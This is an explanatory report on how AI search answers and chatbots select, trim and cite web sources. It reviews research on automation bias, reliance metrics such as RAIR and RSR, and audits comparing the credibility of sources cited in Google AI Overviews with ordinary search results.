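# How AI interfaces select, rank and omit information, and how this affects user trust

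## How an AI interface decides what a user sees

AI interfaces are search engines, chatbots and assistants that answer requests with text from a language model. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the user reads the pages. Many systems now return an AI answer, which is text that a language model writes in reply to a query, usually from pages the system has just retrieved. The AI answer appears above the list of links or replaces it. Google calls the AI answer on its ordinary results page an AI Overview, and it offers a separate search called AI Mode for longer questions and follow-ups. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok can also search the web. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps for a user, such as browsing, comparing and buying.

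These systems go through roughly the same series of selections to turn a question into an answer. Engineers call the core of this process retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The system fetches documents, and the model writes from them rather than from its training alone. Each selection drops material, and the user can see only some of what was dropped.

### From question to screen

Suppose someone who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks an AI whether it is safe to also take St John's wort, a herbal supplement that people buy without a prescription for low mood. Doctors warn against the combination because it can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the brain chemical serotonin. A good answer has to include that warning, but the interface could omit it at several stages.

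The system first decides whether to give an AI answer at all. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that it adds to the ordinary results. 9to5Google reported that Google said it had tightened the rules for health queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that Google does not publish the criteria. When no overview appears, the user sees an ordinary results page with no explanation. For seven queries, Xu and colleagues found the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in the page's code, hidden from the user. A chatbot instead either searches the web or replies from training alone. In OpenAI's current developer tools, the model makes that choice. The user's main clue that no search took place is a reply without links.

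If the system does search, it often rewrites the question. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a prompt into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send more specific queries after seeing the first results. It can also use saved memories and a rough location, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Google's model can generate several related queries and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The sertraline question might lead to searches for "St John's wort sertraline interaction" and "serotonin syndrome symptoms".

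Rewriting a user's question as a search query can also lose information. If the user mentioned that they stopped taking sertraline last week and the new query leaves this out, the search may not return pages on how long to wait. Developers who build on OpenAI's search tool receive a record of each search, which usually includes the queries. Whether ordinary users can see the queries depends on the product.

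The system then matches the queries against an index, a store of pages that the company's crawler has visited. This step can exclude whole sites. A page can appear in Google's AI features only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet (a short extract) from it. The site must also be included in those features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. Owners can withhold text with controls such as nosnippet. ChatGPT's search also depends on site owners allowing its crawler. A business that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's tool can limit it to up to 100 chosen domains, block up to 100, or turn off live access so that the model gets only stored pages. If the clearest leaflet on St John's wort is on a hospital site that blocks crawlers, the answer will not draw on it, and nothing on the screen will show that it was left out.

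A first retrieval usually brings back more than the model can use, so systems commonly rerank the candidates with a slower, more careful scoring step and cut the list. OpenAI mentions only "multiple factors" meant to help users find relevant and reliable information. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google documentation that ties the choice to ordinary search ranking. According to that documentation, Google's systems check that the ranked results suit the query and pass snippets from them to the model. Neither company's description includes the weights given to different factors. Google users can scroll past the overview to the ordinary results, but that list answers only the query as typed and may omit pages that the fan-out searches found or ranked too low to use. Chatbot users may have no such list.

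The model receives even less. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI caps the window for web search at 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take more. It also sets a standard limit on the text a search run may return, and lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes another method, in which Claude writes and runs code to remove whatever does not look relevant from the search results before they enter the context window.

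Trimming a page is useful because irrelevant text makes answers worse. But the filter has to estimate which parts are relevant before the model has read the full page. A long leaflet might refer to sertraline only by the name of its drug class, in one line near the end, and a filter that searches for the word "sertraline" would miss that line. The user has no way to notice, because a link to the leaflet looks the same whether the model received all of it or two sentences.

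The model then condenses several extracts into a few sentences, which can drop conditions, disagreements between pages and degrees of doubt. If one page calls the combination dangerous and another only advises talking to a pharmacist, the model has to choose a tone for the answer. Researchers call words that mark doubt, such as "may" or "perhaps", hedging, and they use calibration to mean the match between stated or felt confidence and how often the answer is right. The model can also produce a sentence with no basis in any of the pages. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, treat this as a different failure from plain inaccuracy: the answer may not reflect the retrieved sources even when its citations look relevant.

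Google says the model writes from web results, then cites and links to pages that support what it wrote. The links cover fewer pages than the search did. OpenAI's inline citations show only the most relevant references, while a separate "sources" list, which is often longer, includes every address the model consulted. xAI's *Citations* likewise distinguishes the links in an agent's text from all the sources the agent encountered. Those complete lists go to developers. ChatGPT users get a Sources button, where available, that opens the cited sources and other relevant links. Users can therefore see some of what the inline citations omit, but even a complete list doesn't show why a page went unused.

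A citation is useful only if it has citation support, meaning that the cited page contains the claim attributed to it. Someone has to open the page to check this. OpenAI advises users to do so and warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

Layout is the last stage of selection and the easiest to see. An AI Overview appears above the other results, and a long one hides its lower part behind a "Show more" button. If the serotonin warning is in the hidden part, the user has to click to read it, but can at least see from the button that there is more. Google can show links as icons in the text, grouped cards or expandable carousels, and it weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources.

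Google often changes how its AI search features display links. In October 2026, Budaraju (2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, and Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* that AI Overviews and AI Mode would carry more inline links. A month earlier, Schwartz (2026) noticed in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* that some ordinary-looking links at the bottom of AI Overviews open AI Mode instead of a website. Counting links can therefore overstate how many lead to a source.

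### What an agent adds

An agent may repeat these steps many times. OpenAI's reasoning models can search, open a page, look for a passage within it and search again. The assistant that Chanda and colleagues built for doctors checks whether it has enough evidence, rewrites its query to fill the gaps and retrieves again before it answers. Information omitted in an early round can affect every later one.

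The agent also picks among options. Asked to buy a sleep supplement that is safe with sertraline, it would look through shop pages, rule out most of the products and put one in the basket. Google tells site owners that browser agents may read a page from a screenshot, from its underlying code structure or from the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that screen readers use. One agent might therefore see a warning that appears only in a product photo, while another misses it. The order of the products may also affect the choice. A position effect is a change in an item's chance of being chosen that is due only to where it appears in a list or on a page.

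ChatGPT's restaurant search is a mild example of this kind of selection. It shows reservation times only where a supported provider (OpenTable, Resy or Yelp) has information for the restaurant, so a restaurant that takes bookings only by telephone gets no Reserve button. The user still chooses a table and confirms the booking. An agent with more freedom could show a single result and omit the alternatives.

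Finally, the agent shows its user a trace, a record of its steps, actions and reasons, which is also a selection from a longer history. A user who doubts an AI answer can open the cited pages, but one who doubts a finished purchase would have to repeat at least part of the comparison they had delegated to the agent.

### Trust, reliance and understanding

Trust is a person's belief that a system or its output is accurate and dependable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For example, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had people rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is acting on a system's output. Researchers measure it by observing what people do, such as whether they change an answer after seeing the system's advice.

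Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's recommendation anyway, as the best option available. A client may also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Some researchers do not keep to this distinction and infer "demonstrated trust" from behaviour, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, so readers cannot tell from the word "trust" in a title what a study measured.

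Understanding is different from trusting an answer or following it. It means grasping the subject, or why the system gave the answer. Someone could trust the answer about St John's wort and follow it, yet be unable to explain the danger. In some studies, participants rate their own understanding, which records only their impression of it. Asking them questions about the content afterwards tests it more directly.

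Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. One common source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. Suppose a person asks an AI system about taking two pills together. If the system wrongly answers that the combination is safe and the person takes both, the person makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. If the answer covers only side effects, and the person assumes there are no interactions and never asks a pharmacist, the person makes an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no warning. "Omission" here refers to the user's failure to act, not to the information missing from the answer.

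### Scoring reliance

Researchers can't tell whether advice changed a decision unless they know what the person would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore borrowed a procedure from older research on human advisers, in which the person answers, sees the advice and then answers again. If the first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures therefore count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

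Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all such cases

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

RSR = cases in which the person kept their own answer ÷ all such cases

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The following invented example uses 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines and assumes the person changes nothing when the AI agrees with them.

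| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Questions | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps own answer in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

RAIR is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, and RSR is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The person gains 15 right answers and loses 6, so the number of right answers rises from 70 to 79. This would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, even though the person abandoned a right answer in 6 of the 10 cases where the AI contradicted it.

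The AI alone would have scored 80. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test for a task as a whole, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and AI together score higher than either would alone. A score of 79 fails this test because it is below the AI's 80. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 90.

A person could do that only if the AI's mistakes had a pattern they could detect. Otherwise, the best policy is to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the AI. Here that means always following the AI, which gives a score of 80, a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Chanda and colleagues describe a high RAIR with an RSR near zero as the mark of automation bias, yet no other policy would do better here. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related objection, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance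 lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often a person follows the advice from how well they can tell one situation from another. An RSR of 40% could come from a careless reader, or from a careful one whose screen showed nothing that would have exposed the error.

The measured rate of overreliance also depends on how it is defined. An older measure counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person was wrong to begin with. In the invented example, that makes 16 cases out of 20, or 80%, whereas the RSR implies 60%. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the older measure, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two used a third scheme, so rates from different studies are often not comparable. Overreliance is also harder to measure in search, because someone who looks up St John's wort often has no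 first answer to record, and asking for one changes the task.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use different methods to study how AI interfaces present information and how people respond to it. Most of the explanations for why people follow machines come from theory and early laboratory work on automated advice. In audits, researchers send queries to deployed systems and check the responses against the sources, which shows what a system displays but not how readers respond. In experiments on agents, researchers vary the order or wording of options and record what the agent picks.

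Experiments on users randomly assign people to different versions of an answer, so they can establish cause, but the participants are often lay people with little at stake. Studies of doctors and other professionals test experts, usually with fewer participants. In usability studies, researchers watch people work with an agent and its trace. Browsing data and field experiments capture behaviour in daily life, but whether someone clicks is weak evidence of what they believed. Surveys record what people report about their own trust and habits.

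## Theory and early experiments on relying on automated advice

Psychologists studied how people rely on machines long before AI answers existed. They had pilots, control-room operators and students in simulators watch an automated system and step in when it failed.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants that run automatically but leave a person to handle whatever goes wrong. The company installs the automatic system because it controls the process better than the operator does, yet it asks the operator to check that the system is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't follow its decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

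An operator who rarely controls the plant loses the skill to do so, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display on which very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because an operator can copy down the readings without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so Bainbridge recommended that such systems fail obviously.

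People who use AI search are in a similar position. Someone who asks whether St John's wort is safe with sertraline usually doesn't know, so they will find it hard to judge the answer, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. The comparison is weaker for attention, because a search takes a minute and a control-room shift takes hours. Long periods of watching could still matter for people who supervise AI agents.

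*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse means relying on it too much, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse means neglecting automation that would help, often because of frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a job without considering the effect on the people who do it. Misuse and disuse are close to what later researchers call overreliance and underreliance, and a remedy for one can cause the other. For example, a warning on every AI answer might reduce misuse at first, but people might then start to ignore it, as they do with frequent false alarms.

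Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches the system's ability, which may mean reducing it. A person can trust a system too much or too little. Some people's trust also hardly changes between a good system and a poor one, which Lee and See called low resolution. Trust can also lack specificity, as when someone trusts a chatbot equally on all drugs although it answers questions about common ones well and questions about rare ones badly.

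Users often never learn whether an AI system's earlier answers were right, so they have to judge the system by other signs. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out that generative AI explains its recommendations, and that a fluent explanation may make an answer seem more credible even when the reasoning is weak.

### Errors in the flight simulator

In the late 1990s, a group that included the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka measured how often people make omission and commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that the group published in 1999. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an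 automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%), so the errors came from having the aid rather than from general inattention. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and almost a quarter of students followed all six. The aid still improved their total score, from about 84 correct responses to about 89.

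The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this correlation is hard to interpret, because students who caught more bad instructions would also have counted more of them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

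A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling students during training that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Teaching students about omission and commission errors had no effect on omission errors but did reduce commission errors. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six bad instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The "Verify" prompt resembles the standing advice to check a chatbot's answers, so its failure is a reason to doubt that such advice helps much.

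The students had little training and only course credit at stake, but professionals, including doctors in medical trials, make these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they often "remembered" expected signs that had not been there.

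Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed such experiments and explained both kinds of error as failures of attention. Complacency, in this research, means that people detect fewer faults when a machine does a job than when they do it by hand. It appears mostly when other tasks compete for their attention, and is worse when a system's reliability stays constant than when it varies. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias has much the same source, because people give contrary evidence too little attention, sometimes even when they look straight at it. Both experts and novices are susceptible, and training does not easily remove the problem. In one simulator study they discuss, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce its power to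 idle.

This account implies that a more reliable system can make its users worse at catching the errors that remain. Each time someone accepts an answer unchecked and nothing goes wrong, they have less reason to check the next one.

### When a check is worth making

People may also skip a check because it seems to cost more than it is worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves or verifying the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. They set out the argument in words, but a simple inequality expresses the part about checking. A person checks if:

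believed chance of error × loss from an error × chance that checking finds it > cost of checking

Suppose a user thinks an AI answer has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, an error would waste 20 minutes, and a check would find half of all errors. Checking would save an average of 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 minute, so the user would check if it took 30 seconds but not if it took two minutes.

An interface can change how long it takes to check advice. A link that opens the cited page at the right sentence might reduce a two-minute check to 30 seconds. An interface can also change how likely users think an error is, as in the second and third rows below.

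| What the user sees | Believed chance of error | Average time saved by checking | Two-minute check | 30-second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain answer | 0.1 | 1 minute | Skips | Makes |
| An answer with a specific warning | 0.3 | 3 minutes | Makes | Makes |
| An answer in a very confident tone | 0.02 | 12 seconds | Skips | Skips |

The inequality depends on the user's beliefs, which may be false. If confident answers are wrong 2% of the time, skipping both checks is sensible, even though the user will occasionally accept an error. If they are wrong 30% of the time, the confident tone has misled the user into skipping worthwhile checks.

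Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

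The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and gave no benefit over the bare suggestion. In one group of 15 people, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. People also overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

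These results are strong evidence that overreliance depends on the effort required and the reward offered, but mazes are unusually easy to check because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. Errors in the written reasons an AI gives for its answer are harder to see, and finding them may take as much knowledge as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

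The cost-benefit account and the attention account differ most over the effect of stakes. If people skip checks because the reward is too small, a larger reward should make them more careful, but it may not if they look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Money made people more careful in the maze experiments, but accountability did not have that effect on Mosier's pilots. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice from an AI made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy. In Skitka's simulator, students could check the instructions by glancing at the same screen, yet they followed most of the bad ones. The joystick task needed constant attention, though, so even a glance took some attention away from it, and the two accounts overlap here.

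### Making people think first

Designers can also interrupt the habit of accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, interventions that push people to think analytically when they make a decision. Doctors already used some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals online and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove. Three forcing designs delayed the AI's suggestion. One made people answer first and then let them change their answer, another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the two plain designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.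 A further group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did far worse than with no AI. The designs also brought no gain across all questions, which Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute to people following the AI less even when it was right. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking.

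The forcing designs reduced user satisfaction less than the paper's abstract suggests. People rated them as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the plain designs. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences were not statistically significant. Liking and trusting a system more was correlated with doing worse when the AI was wrong, which is a clearer sign of a trade-off. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also increase mental effort and harm performance.

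People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, gained more from forcing than others did. When success required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, only they improved significantly on the questions the AI got wrong.

Later tests have not settled how well forcing works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a version in which people gave their own judgement first and saw the AI's advice only if it differed from theirs. They followed the advice less than people in the comparison condition, but overall performance did not differ significantly. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong (RSR) and changed 59% of their wrong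 answers when the advice was right (RAIR).

Forcing therefore makes most sense where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice. Asking people for their own answer first is also hard to apply to search, because they often don't have one.

### Predictions for AI answers

A citation makes an answer easier to check, which should lead to more checks, but it may also make the answer seem more reliable. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and links could have the same effect. In the illustrative case, suppose links cut the check to 30 seconds but also lower the believed chance of error from 0.1 to 0.04. The check now saves an average of 24 seconds, less than the time it takes, so the user skips it. The inequality does not show which effect is larger in practice, but it does predict that citations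 will help less with missing information than with false claims, because reading the cited sentence is unlikely to reveal a warning that the answer left out.

A confidence display should help if it varies with accuracy, since users could then check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. If every answer carries the same caution, users can't tell which ones to check, and the history of false alarms suggests that they will stop noticing the caution. Even a display that varies may not be enough. One of Buçinca and colleagues' plain designs showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and it did not differ significantly from the design with only an explanation. The theories also don't cover how readers translate a word such as "may" into a chance of error.

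For rank order, the theories predict only that people will favour items near the top, because reading further takes effort. People would also favour those items if they believed that the system puts the best ones first. Neither explanation predicts how large the position effect should be. Both concern human effort and belief, so they don't predict which position an AI agent will favour when choosing from a list.

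These theories explain least about sources that the system never shows. Skitka's students could have caught every mistake by looking at the map and gauges, but a reader of an AI answer has no similar way to check which pages the system ignored.

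## Audits of the sources that AI answers cite

Readers of an AI answer can see which pages it cites, but not how those pages compare with ordinary search results. Auditors collect both sets of pages, often for thousands of queries, then score the sites and check the answers against the cited pages.

### How an audit works

Auditors start by choosing queries. A fixed list lets them repeat the same searches later and attribute any change to the system. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, did this with 11,372 English queries, most of them from existing collections of real searches. But a fixed list goes out of date, so Xu and colleagues searched for whatever was popular at the time. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their program copied searches in 19 categories from Google Trends, Google's public record of popular searches, collecting 55,393 in total.

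The program typed each query into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser with no history or cookies. If an AI Overview appeared, the program clicked "Show more" and saved the full text, its links and the other links on the first page of results. It then visited the cited pages and saved their text.

Auditors score the sites by looking them up in a database of credibility ratings. Xu and colleagues used PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Nearly all such scores apply to a whole site, so a careless article on a good site gets a high score.

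Checking what an answer says takes two more steps. A language model splits the answer into single claims. For example, it split a sentence about the 2026 American football draft into one claim about the dates and city and another about the venues. The model then compares each claim with the text of the cited pages and gives a verdict. Two people who checked this work found that 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty and that the model had missed 273 facts. They agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

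### How often AI Overviews appear

Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 13.7% of their queries. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. For questions beginning with "how", the rate was 84.3%. Google says it is cautious on sensitive topics, but overviews appeared more often for health queries (26.6%) than for political ones (7.5%).

The overall figure is low because the queries were trending ones, about half of them on sport. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries of many kinds in December 2025 and got an overview for 65.6% of them. The share was 51.5% among 5,000 queries chosen to represent real searches and 8.1% in a separate set of trending queries. About half is therefore a better estimate for everyday searches in the United States.

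Aral and colleagues measured how quickly AI Overviews spread by running the same list of queries at different times. They ran it in late 2024 in the seven countries that then had overviews, repeated it there about ten months later, and extended it to 236 more countries in October and November 2025, collecting 2.8 million search results. The number of countries with overviews rose from seven to 229, and the share of queries that triggered one in the United States rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical, the increase must have come from changes in Google's systems rather than in people's searches. France still had no overviews in 2025, but Google launched them there on 22 July 2026, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

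The largest change was in Covid queries, where the share that AI answered rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link the rise to an order President Trump signed in January 2025, which ended federal efforts against online Covid misinformation, and write that exposure jumped "almost overnight". But two snapshots ten months apart can't show when or why the change happened, and the Covid category contained only 74 queries. No other topic rose nearly as steeply, which suggests that Google lifted a specific restriction, but the link to the order is a guess. Only half of the AI answers about Covid showed references, compared with 92% of other AI answers.

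### Which sites AI Overviews cite

The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight links. On average, 29.8% of the domains (websites) that an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, which had about 32 links by their count, and 52% did not appear among the top ten links. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found almost the same top-ten share, 53%, with 4,706 different queries in September 2025. They also found that 27% of the domains were missing from the top 100 results.

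Query fan-out could explain many of the citations to sites absent from the first page of search results, because an overview can draw on searches that the user never typed. In Xu and colleagues' data, these sites had an average credibility of 0.757, compared with 0.724 for cited sites that were on the first page.

Grossman and colleagues measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. For example, two lists of nine pages that share three contain 15 distinct pages and score 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. The average score was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Google's Gemini model, even though Google builds its overviews with a version of Gemini.

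Some of this difference is chance, since the same query can return different sources each time. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, the two sets of overview sources had a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary results. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also changed the overview's sources more than they changed the ordinary results. The sources change much more over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, 18% of the overviews' pages appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Someone who returns to an overview to check a source may therefore find that it is no longer there.

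Auditors disagree about whether AI Overviews favour large sites. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most popular sites, and less often to little-visited ones. They warn that this could concentrate the market for information. Other audits point the other way:

| Measure | Ordinary results | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked source is one of the 1,000 most popular sites (Grossman and colleagues) | 52.7% | 40.0% |
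| Cited domains among the 1,000 most visited (Kirsten and colleagues) | 38% | 34% |
| Links that go to the five most frequent sites (Xu and colleagues) | 47.0% | 20.0% |

Geography may explain the difference. Aral and colleagues searched in 243 countries, where ordinary results may include local sites that rank low worldwide, while the other three teams searched mainly or only from the United States. The teams also used different popularity lists, which may explain some of the difference. Nobody has tested either explanation, but the evidence suggests that overviews do not steer American users towards the biggest sites.

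Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers were less varied. They used a language model to turn each sentence of an overview, and each snippet on the results page, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Variety is the average distance between all pairs:

variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so text that keeps making the same point scores close to zero for variety. Overviews scored lower than ordinary results on every topic. The gap remained after the researchers paraphrased a sample of both kinds of text to remove differences in writing style. But irrelevant snippets also raise a results page's score, so a lower score does not prove that readers lose anything useful.

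Publishers' choices also affect which sources AI answers cite. They can keep their content out of Gemini by blocking Google-Extended, and Google says that this has no effect on AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that blocked Google-Extended, including Reuters, the BBC and the *New York Times*. AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that blocked it, even though AI Overviews could access their content. The reason is unclear, because these sites may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

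### Are the cited sites less credible?

The two largest audits reached different conclusions about the credibility of cited sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sites than ordinary search results did, while Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible on average.

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
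| Location | 243 countries | United States |
| Queries | Fixed list, two-thirds questions | Trending searches, half on sport |
| Credibility scale | Media Bias/Fact Check: "high", or "medium" and "low" combined | PC1, from 0 to 1 |
| AI sources with a rating | 19% | 60% |
| Ordinary results with a rating | 21% | 49% |
| AI sources, compared with ordinary results | Less credible | More credible (0.732 and 0.611) |

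Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news and other media sites, had no rating for about four-fifths of the domains that Aral and colleagues collected, so their result describes a minority of sources. They also counted sites rated "medium" as low in credibility, so an overview that cited more "medium" news outlets would look worse on their measure even if it cited no more conspiracy sites.

The choice of scale does not explain the whole disagreement. Xu and colleagues rescored their links with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual accuracy ratings, and AI Overviews still scored higher, at 0.696 to 0.590. Aral and colleagues used slightly different ratings from the same organisation.

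The choice of links to compare matters more. In Xu and colleagues' data, social media, video and similar platforms made up 49.9% of first-page links but 14.2% of links in AI Overviews. Those platforms score poorly and lower the average for ordinary results. When the researchers kept only sites that also appeared in one of two other credibility databases, the overviews' lead on PC1 shrank from 0.122 to 0.008 with one database and 0.005 with the other. Ordinary results in those smaller samples averaged about 0.8, so they probably included few social media links. The overviews' lead therefore seems to come mostly from citing fewer social media pages, and little from choosing better news sites.

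Position on the page matters as well, because people mostly read the links near the top. Xu and colleagues compared each overview with different numbers of ordinary links for the same query:

| Ordinary links included | AI Overview sources | Ordinary links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
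| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The first one or two links on the results page lead to slightly more credible sites than the overview cites, but the links further down include much less credible ones.

In a third comparison, Grossman and colleagues asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for. They looked up the sources in Media Bias/Fact Check, which had ratings for about half of them. The share with a medium or low rating was 11.4% for AI Overviews, 10.6% for ordinary results and 15.0% for Gemini. The difference between AI Overviews and ordinary results is in the same direction as Aral and colleagues found, but it is less than one percentage point.

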